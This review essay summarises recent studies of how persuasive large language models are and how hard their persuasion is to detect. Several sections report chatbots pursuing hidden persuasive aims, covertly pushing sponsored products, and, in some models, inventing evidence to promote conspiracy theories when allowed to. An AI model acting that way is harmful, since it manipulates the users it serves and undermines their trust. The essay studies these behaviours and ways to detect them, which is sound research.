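*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The pooled Hedges' g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the LLM's average minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). If attitude scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be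 an LLM advantage of half a point.

The results varied widely around the average, and chance would explain only about a quarter of that variation. Hölbling and colleagues could explain most of the variation with a statistical model that combined the LLM used, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. But they acknowledge that a model with that many factors can fit 12 results almost regardless of what caused them. Their model also implies that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

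Parity was a fair summary of the particular studies reviewed. The search ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 results came from single messages. Two results measured rated persuasiveness (how effective readers thought a message was) rather than persuasive effect.

Almost half of the participants came from one paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared an LLM with ordinary campaign methods. Three of the same researchers later tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). This time the LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

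### AI against debaters and canvassers

Matching the persuasiveness of an online worker or an advertisement is a modest achievement for AI. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders they could find. They published their plans before collecting the data, then ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

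In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. They then exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to focus on information.

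To find the most persuasive humans, the organisers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
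| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. It beat every group, and no individual did reliably better. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, who had more room to move than those who already agreed. The lead was 8.7 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of starting views and 3.7 points for those three-quarters of the way up.

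The coached debaters had two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their old conversations had worked and read what the AI would have said in their place. They came back writing longer messages with about half as many checkable claims again. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points in the same experiment, compared with 6.0 over the uncoached debaters in theirs. (The table's 4.6 comes from pooling the experiments.)

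Limiting the AI to roughly human speed and message length did close the gap. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues held one version of the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. The coached champion debaters, who had weeks of preparation, tied with this version, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

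The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the researchers think this is why it lost its lead. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it changed speed, length and the number of facts together. *Just the Facts* (2026) helps separate these factors. In conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, an AI that gave no evidence was less effective, while one that wrote half as many words was not detectably worse. This suggests that facts matter more than length, although halving the words is a much milder change than the restriction, which cut each message by four-fifths.

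The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence.

This result is the basis for the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers. The ratio is much less certain than it sounds, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is more certain, with a confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1. It is also easier for people to donate from an unexpected bonus than from their own pocket, and these canvassers normally persuade people aloud.

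### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI that persuades with facts does better when the facts are on its side. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued for or against the theory.

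| Model and instruction | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was on average no more persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. Arguing against a theory produced more very large changes, though. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the AI argued for the theory. Participants still rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger, so ratings again did not match effects.

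The researchers did not include a separate control group, because earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change among people who discussed something else. The comparison between arguing for and against does not require one, since the researchers randomly assigned people to the two sides.

Requiring the AI to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost intact. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it argued for the theory with fewer false claims and had only 64% of the original effect.

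The remaining 64% matters because an accuracy rule can't stop card stacking, the selective use of facts. A model can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s and let the participant infer that another is happening today.

An accuracy rule also helps only if someone imposes it. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build this resistance into a capable model, but the other three models lacked it.

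The new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least straight away. In the first experiment, participants were told in a second conversation that the AI had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People outside an experiment rarely get a correction that prompt or that specific.

Participants also seem to have been more careful about what they would say in public than about what they came to believe. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. Participants only wrote mock posts and said how likely they were to share them.

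### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people agreed to discuss a subject chosen in advance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried something closer to ordinary use. They assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.
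- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The 21 points are not comparable to the 13 points in Hackenburg's experiments, which measured movement on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than the share of people on each side.

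The overt conversation shows that the participants were not unusually hard to persuade. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which would make an effect as small as 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero.

The difference in timing is unlikely to explain the gap. The overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade. But if only 40% of the overt effect had remained, about the same share as after a month in the 2025 experiments, it would have been 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

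The difference more likely comes from how much argument people received. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may hardly ever mention economic policy, so a chatbot that waits for the topic to come up has few chances to argue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this, since models instructed to argue for a side moved people, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. Secrecy is probably not the cause, because in *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

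### Does the laboratory exaggerate?

Kalla's team conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The argument is easier to weigh with a simple formula:

average effect on everyone contacted = share who take part × average effect on those who do

Nearly everyone recruited for a laboratory experiment takes part, because the researchers pay them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the November midterms. Only 1.7% replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, the average effect across everyone texted would have been 0.017 × 13 = 0.22 points. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If only those people had moved by 13 points, the average would have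 been 0.02 to 0.04 points.

Human canvassers also meet closed doors, so low reply rates do not make the technology useless to a campaign. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people and puts LLM persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. The saving is about a quarter to a half, far less than the near-zero price of generating text would suggest. The estimate predates the models that beat the debaters, so the saving may now be larger. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaign systems that can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, and a West Virginia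 candidate who uses them despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI".

The people who do reply may also be harder to persuade than paid volunteers. Tadepalli suggests that people willing to join such an experiment probably don't hold their views very strongly. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments before national elections that are consistent with this. In the United States, where most voters had settled on a candidate, chatbots moved supporters of Kamala Harris almost 4 points towards Donald Trump, and his supporters about 2.3 points towards her. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. The American effects were weaker a month later, and few people changed how they planned to vote.

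DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained. A rival campaign would still have good reason to issue such warnings.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world, but his evidence from the midterms does not establish this. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. A party can lose ground for many reasons, though, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Most of that money also went to advertisements rather than the long conversations that worked in the laboratory. The foreign influence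 campaigns he describes as failures mostly posted messages that nobody answered, so they too are better evidence about reach than about conversation.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view more cautiously, judging that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. He also counts winning attention and building relationships as parts of persuasion. By that definition, a 14-minute conversation with a paid stranger leaves out much of what a good human persuader does.

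Defenders of the laboratory results can point to effects on behaviour as well as on answers to a scale. Participants gave real money to Save the Children, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. This answers the suspicion that people merely tell researchers what they want to hear. The objection about attention remains, since these participants had also agreed to talk. Researchers also cannot infer effects on behaviour from effects on attitudes, or the reverse. Hackenburg's team note that the two can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information do less to produce political action.

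A better reply is that some persuaders already have people's attention. Unlike a campaign, a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to interrupt voters to reach them. The eight-week experiment tests this case most directly. Its result is reassuring about a chatbot that waits for a single topic to come up, but less so about one that raises political subjects itself, or about users who ask a chatbot to make the case for a candidate. Those users have chosen an openly persuasive conversation, much like the one that moved opinion by 21 points.

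## Is persuasion written by AI harder to detect?

Someone who asks a chatbot to argue a case knows that the reply will try to persuade them, but readers of a news site or of a chatbot's advice often have no such warning. A detector could provide one. Detecting that a machine wrote a text is different from detecting that the text tries to persuade. If a town council uses an LLM to write a notice about library hours, an authorship detector should flag the notice, but a persuasion detector should not. A persuasive leaflet that a resident wrote without AI should be flagged only by the persuasion detector.

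### Who wrote it, and does it persuade?

In a real influence campaign, detecting persuasion and detecting AI authorship needed different evidence. To look for persuasion, *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to a pro-Russian operation with 2,385 articles from the French press. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative. On average, 11% of their sentences contained quotations, against 32% in the press articles. These measures don't show that a machine wrote a text, and alone they don't prove that it is propaganda, because an honest opinion column might differ from news reports in the same ways.

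The best evidence of machine authorship was text that the operators forgot to delete. Articles on 50 of the 84 websites contained this text, such as the LLM's comments on its own instructions. One article had a ten-point checklist, which included condemning President Macron and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. The checklist is also better evidence of an intention to persuade than any measure of style, but detection can't depend on operators making such mistakes.

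People are poor judges of authorship without leftovers like these. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites a test by Richter and Larsson in which people recognised 67% of human-written texts but as few as 32% of LLM-written ones. At those rates, they called about a third of each kind machine-written, which is no better than chance.

### The Persuaficial experiment

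Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, asked whether persuasion itself is harder to detect when an LLM has written it. They started with human-written texts from three sources: the 2023 news corpus in its six languages, tweets by diplomats and government authorities from DIPROMATS, and ChangeMyView. From each source, and from each language of the news corpus, they took about 500 persuasive texts and 500 non-persuasive ones. Four LLMs then produced new versions of the persuasive texts in four ways:

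- A paraphrase kept the meaning and the level of persuasion.
- An intensified rewrite made the persuasion stronger.
- A subtle rewrite kept the content but made the persuasion less noticeable.
- In free writing, the model saw only a neutral one-sentence summary and wrote a new persuasive text from it.

The resulting collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts, with 16 AI versions of each original. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English versions and agreed that 88.2% kept the facts, contained persuasion and followed the instruction. Most of the failures were small factual errors, and 97.7% of the versions met the other two criteria.

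The same four models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then served as zero-shot detectors. Each received a definition of persuasion and the names of the six technique categories, and answered yes or no.

| AI version | Average F1 compared with human-written text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.67% lower |
| Intensified rewrite | 5.33% higher |
| Free writing | 9.75% higher |
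| Subtle rewrite | 20.42% lower |

These are relative changes for the English texts, so a 20% fall would lower a score from 0.75 to 0.60. The pattern was the same in the other five languages, where subtle rewriting lowered F1 by 9% to 43%.

The detectors' performance depended on the instruction the writing model received, and AI authorship by itself made almost no difference. An LLM wrote both the paraphrases and the subtle rewrites, yet the detectors did about as well on the paraphrases as on the human originals.

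*When Agents Persuade* supports the result for free writing. Its detector, trained on labelled articles, flagged 99% of the propaganda articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. But it also flagged 14% of the ordinary articles by Llama and 25% of those by Mistral.

### What the averages hide

F1 combines missed texts with false alarms, but Persuaficial's design makes it possible to separate them. Every test of a detector on a given source used the same 500 non-persuasive texts, so its number of false alarms never changed. If a detector wrongly flags f of those texts and finds h of the 500 persuasive ones, then:

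F1 = 2h / (h + 500 + f)

On the English news texts, GPT-4.1 mini's published scores fit f = 115. Its F1 of 0.740 on human-written persuasion then means that h is 361, or 72% of the texts. The same calculation for every detector gives these results:

| Detector | Non-persuasive texts wrongly flagged | Human persuasion found | Subtle AI persuasion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
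| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

All four detectors found at least 99% of the freely written texts. On subtle rewrites, the detectors that raised the fewest false alarms missed the most. The researchers instructed all four to be very conservative and to answer "no" when unsure, which probably made them miss more subtle texts and so contributed to the 20% drop. With a less cautious instruction, the detectors would probably catch more of these texts but also raise more false alarms.

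The ChangeMyView results are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.667 on the human-written replies, the same as a program that always answers "yes". By the same calculation, it flagged 477 of the 500 supposedly non-persuasive replies. If these were replies that failed to win a delta (awarded for changing someone's view), flagging them was reasonable, because they were still attempts to persuade. Since the detector already flagged nearly everything, subtle rewriting had little room to lower its F1, which fell by only 6%.

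The detectors were also smaller models from early 2025 or slightly before, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. Modzelewski and colleagues used zero-shot detectors instead of fine-tuned ones because fine-tuned models often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. But fine-tuning can help on familiar text. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were worse than a fine-tuned transformer at finding propaganda techniques in news articles. A detector trained on subtle rewrites might miss fewer of them.

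### Hidden persuasion, or less of it?

A subtle rewrite may escape a detector because it hides its persuasion or because it contains less persuasion. The human check can't show which, because the annotators passed a text if it contained any persuasion, and they knew what it was supposed to do from comparing it with its instructions. Nobody measured how the texts affected readers.

In an online shopping experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both how visible persuasion was and how well it worked. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, they asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot. One in five books, chosen at random, was "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were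 sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| What the chatbot did | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Compared with neutral descriptions, ordinary persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34 points and the detection score by 14. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the increases were 14 and 6 points, about 40% as large in both cases. This suggests that subtle persuasion is often harder to spot because there is less of it, though these results are for detection by shoppers, not software. The subtle chatbot still had a large effect, since people chose sponsored books about 50% more often than they did with neutral descriptions.

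### How AI persuasion differs in style

Modzelewski's team also compared the style of 1,500 persuasive English texts written by people with that of AI versions of the same texts. A program measured 196 features of each text, such as the share of nouns and the frequency of commas. For each feature, the team took the difference between each AI text and its human original, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The result, a paired Cohen's d, is 0 if the AI texts and the originals have the same average. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.82 means about 79% of the AI texts score higher than their originals on that feature.

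The AI texts generally had a more varied vocabulary and repeated fewer words. They used more content words, such as nouns and verbs, and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". They also tended to have more commas and dashes and fewer inverted sentences. GPT-4.1 mini's texts had a higher share of distinct content words than the human ones, with d = 0.82 for paraphrases and d = 1.41 for free writing. Length may explain part of the larger difference in free writing, because the freely written English texts averaged 60 words, against 117 for the human ones, and a shorter text has fewer chances to repeat a word. Length explains little of the difference for paraphrases, which averaged 111 words.

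Other features depended on the instruction. Intensified rewrites had more comparatives and superlatives, and free writing had more commands. Subtle rewrites used more tentative language and plain statements, which is another sign that they may contain less persuasion.

The team did not compare persuasive AI texts with non-persuasive ones, so these features cannot be treated as signs of persuasion. A varied vocabulary, for example, may be typical of anything an LLM writes. The features are more useful for detecting authorship. The team trained classifiers on them to tell GPT-4.1 mini's texts from the human ones, and the best were right 76% of the time for paraphrases, 87% for subtle rewrites and 98% for free writing. Subtle rewriting made persuasion harder to detect, but it left clearer signs of machine authorship than paraphrasing did.

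An authorship detector is still a poor substitute for a persuasion detector, because it would flag the council's AI-written notice about library hours and ignore the persuasive leaflet a resident wrote. These classifiers had also been trained on texts by the same model on similar subjects. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* cites evidence that general-purpose authorship detectors perform poorly, while detectors for a single domain can be almost perfect.

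### Persuasion spread over a conversation

The Persuaficial detectors each read one short text, but a chatbot can persuade by describing some options more favorably than others over several replies. In the shopping experiment, the strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. These are only correlations, because the experiment didn't control when the models used each tactic. A single-text detector could still miss such tactics, since a flat description looks neutral until it is compared with an enthusiastic description of another book in an earlier message.

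Longer conversations also give a persuader more chances. Bozdag and colleagues cite research in which LLMs were more persuasive with four turns than with one. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a single 15-minute spoken conversation measurably changed people's opinions. The paper recommends tracking both the techniques a model uses and how the meaning of the conversation drifts from turn to turn.

Checking a chatbot's replies for manipulation one at a time has not worked well. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) wanted to warn people when a chatbot was manipulating them. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). An LLM classifier hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11). False alarms also add up over a conversation. A detector that wrongly flags 23% of innocent replies, as GPT-4.1 mini did with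 news texts, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in ten innocent replies if its errors are independent.

Persuasion by AI is hard to detect even from the whole conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conversations the model had a hidden aim. GPT-4o then scored the full transcripts using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. For eight of the nine scores, the correlation with how far people's beliefs moved was between −0.05 and 0.04. For the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, it was 0.14.

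The LLMs may still have identified manipulation correctly with those prompts, since a manipulative conversation can fail to change anyone's mind. They did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the belief change itself, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. The models also had each person's starting belief, which may account for part of the improvement because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can hardly move up.

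Some researchers avoid the problem by using information from inside the persuader. Smith and colleagues had their manipulative chatbot plan its tactic before each reply, and based their warnings on that plan. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that scores manipulation over whole dialogues, uses a model's written thoughts as well as its replies. It also checks whether the user's way of reasoning has changed, because a softer tone alone does not show manipulation. However, someone checking a commercial chatbot from outside may see only its replies.

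Persuasion that is hard to detect is not necessarily powerful. The chatbot that Kalla's team used to argue covertly for eight weeks barely changed anyone's views. The AI that beat champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues argued openly, and its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. A detector that looks for the 23 techniques in the news corpus has no label for supplying a lot of information.

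## What are persuasion detectors used for, and what do their errors cost?

A researcher measuring how much loaded language a newspaper prints can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable on a platform that deletes every post its detector flags. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common manipulation is, as well as on the detector.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 paragraphs, of which 5% are manipulative. Its detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

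| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not manipulative | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flags are correct, a precision of 32%. If half the paragraphs in a test set were manipulative, 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.90 instead of 0.47. A good score on such a test set is therefore a poor predictor of how well the detector will work on ordinary text.

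If moderators spend two minutes on each flag, they will spend 15 hours on manipulative paragraphs and about 32 hours on innocent ones. If the platform instead deletes every flagged paragraph, it will remove a tenth of the innocent ones. With a stricter threshold, the detector would flag fewer innocent paragraphs but miss more manipulative ones. At 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag 300 manipulative paragraphs and 95 innocent ones, and miss 200 manipulative paragraphs.

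False-alarm rates can be higher than 10%. In the Persuaficial experiment, GPT-4.1 mini caught 72% of the persuasive English news texts and wrongly flagged 23% of the others. At those rates, the platform would get 360 correct flags and 2,185 wrong ones.

### Media analysis

Errors matter less to someone who counts techniques across many articles. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct the total:

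true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the detector flags 14% of paragraphs, so the true share of manipulative paragraphs is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. The analyst still doesn't know which ones they are, but may not need to.

Comparisons between newspapers are riskier, because the detector's error rates can differ between them. If a second newspaper quotes angry politicians more often and the false-alarm rate there is 15%, the detector will flag 19% of its paragraphs even if the true share is also 5%. An analyst who assumed equal error rates would conclude that the second newspaper was about twice as manipulative.

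Lithuania's government funds work on detecting propaganda as part of a research programme on resilience and crisis management. With this funding, Rizgelienė, Zaranka and colleagues trained detectors for Lithuanian news that outperformed GPT-5.3 on most propaganda techniques (*Transformer-Based Detection of Propaganda Techniques in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026). Annotators had found "emotional expression" in 820 of the 1,000 articles in their corpus, and in those articles it covered 39.5% of the text on average. Because the label is so common, measuring how much of an article it covers is more informative than recording whether it occurs.

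### Warnings for readers

A detector can also point out persuasion techniques to readers and let them judge for themselves. Jose, Geeng and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Label?*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,187 people. They added indicators to social media posts that used propaganda techniques and asked people whether they would engage with the posts. Participants were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share posts with indicators. If 24% would share a post without an indicator, then 10% would share it with one if "2.4 times" refers to probabilities, or about 12% if it refers to odds. The effect varied with participants' political affiliation.

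This is good evidence that a correct label can make people less willing to share propaganda. But the experiment measured intentions, and it tested only correct labels. If wrong labels have a similar effect, false alarms discourage people from sharing innocent posts.

Other kinds of label have had mixed results. In *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024), a generic warning reduced people's intention to comment on a post, but the reduction in their intention to share it was not statistically significant (p = .077). Fewer than 4% intended to share even without a warning, which left little room for a reduction. People were more willing to share a post when the label cited how the post had spread than when it cited the source or gave no specific reason.

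Some evidence also comes from real behaviour. People shared fewer posts by 30 Chinese media accounts after Twitter labelled the accounts as state-affiliated. That label describes who owns an account, which is much easier to establish than whether a sentence is propaganda.

Explanations might also teach readers to recognise techniques without help. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) describes an LLM that identifies and explains 14 techniques in political articles. The protection was short-lived, as the title suggests, and according to the subtitle, more than one lesson is needed.

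### A step towards detecting disinformation

In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether analysing persuasion helps LLMs detect disinformation. An LLM first decides which of the six technique categories a text uses and explains each decision. It then rereads the text with this analysis and decides whether the text is disinformation. Across five LLMs and five collections of English articles and posts, the method raised the average F1 from 0.711 to 0.815.

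The list of categories accounts for only a small part of this gain. When Modzelewski's team replaced it with a general definition of persuasion, the average F1 was still 0.791, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model examine the text before it answers. Most of the models were small ones from 2024, and newer models may need less help.

Finding persuasion in a text is only weak evidence that the text is disinformation. The LLMs found at least one category in 92% of the disinformation but also in 72% of the credible texts. If a third of the texts are disinformation, finding persuasion in a text raises the probability that it is disinformation only from 33% to 39%. Some categories are more informative. Attack on reputation, simplification, distraction and manipulative wording were more common in disinformation, while justification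 and call were about equally common in both.

The method's average F1 was 0.392 on texts where the LLMs found no persuasion and 0.847 on the rest. Part of the gap arises because disinformation is rarer in the first group, where it would make up only about one in eight texts if the overall share were a third. But a persuasion detector also can't detect a plainly worded lie, so someone has to check the facts.

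### Auditing everyday conversations

Detectors can also measure how language models write. *Spontaneous Persuasion* examines whether models use persuasion techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. The researchers took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. An LLM then played a user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and talked to one of five models. Half of the 6,000 conversations included an instruction to be persuasive.

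The detector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could give each reply up to three labels from Zeng and colleagues' list of 40 techniques. Without the instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. Logical appeal was the most common technique, in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments.

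The detector's errors probably don't explain why it labelled nearly every reply. On 53 replies that two experts had labelled, its accuracy was 98.1%, which seems to mean that at least one of its labels was right in 52 of them. But its precision was only 58.3%, so the figures for individual techniques are less reliable. Its accuracy was lower on Reddit comments (73.3%), where it may have missed techniques, which would exaggerate the difference between models and people.

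The bigger problem is how broadly the detector defines persuasion. A worked example in its instructions labels an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as a logical appeal. By that standard, a model that explains why more people now avoid gluten is persuading the user. O'Keefe's definition requires an intention to influence, so much of this would count as explanation instead. The finding that models "persuade" in nearly every reply therefore largely means that they give reasons, encouragement or evidence.

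Comparisons within the audit are more useful, because the same detector labelled all the replies and some of its errors should cancel out. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing rose by 18 percentage points, while prompts for the user to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. An auditor could check a new version of a chatbot for the same changes, which would suggest that it had become pushier.

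### Training propaganda out of a model

*When Agents Persuade* used detectors to measure propaganda by LLMs and to check whether training could reduce it. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer, on 485 propaganda articles and 359 others, and it classified whole articles with an F1 of 0.98. Six more RoBERTa classifiers, each for a different technique, labelled sentences with an average F1 of 0.82. The researchers later dropped the classifier for doubt because it agreed poorly with human annotators.

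Researchers gave three LLMs the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked for propaganda based on those claims. GPT-4o used appeals to fear about four times as often as human propagandists did, and flag-waving about three times as often. Telling GPT-4o in advance not to produce propaganda made no real difference; a propaganda detector still flagged 99% of its articles.

The researchers then trained the small Llama 3.1 model on pairs of articles about the same claim, one neutral and one propagandistic. They compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the neutral articles, direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught the model to prefer the neutral article in each pair, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) did both at once. They tested each version by asking for propaganda on 250 new claims:

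| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people read 50 articles by the ORPO version without seeing the detector's labels. One classified 49 as non-propaganda and the other classified all 50 that way, so the reduction is unlikely to come only from fooling the detector. But the test counted rhetorical techniques and did not measure whether the articles changed readers' minds. A model that avoids these techniques could still persuade by supplying a lot of information, which worked well in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The results also don't show whether the trained model can still write a rousing speech for a legitimate campaign.

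The article detector's false positive rate depends on who labels the articles. One annotator labeled 128 Llama-generated articles as non-propaganda, and the detector flagged 13 of them (10%). Two other annotators, who each read half of the same sample, labeled 116 as non-propaganda, and the detector flagged 3 of those (3%). If 5% of articles were propaganda, about a third of the detector's flags would be correct by the first annotator's standard and about two-thirds by the others'.

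The technique classifiers also made mistakes that would be embarrassing on a public platform. They flagged a report as name calling when the reporter was only quoting football fans who had called a goalkeeper "useless". They flagged "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, and a news report about the risk of another earthquake as an appeal to fear.

### The same technique in a health campaign and a fraud

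Even a correct label does not establish manipulation. These two invented messages use the same techniques:

> Without treatment, this infection can kill within days. Book your free vaccination today.

> Without payment, your account will close within hours. Confirm your card details today.

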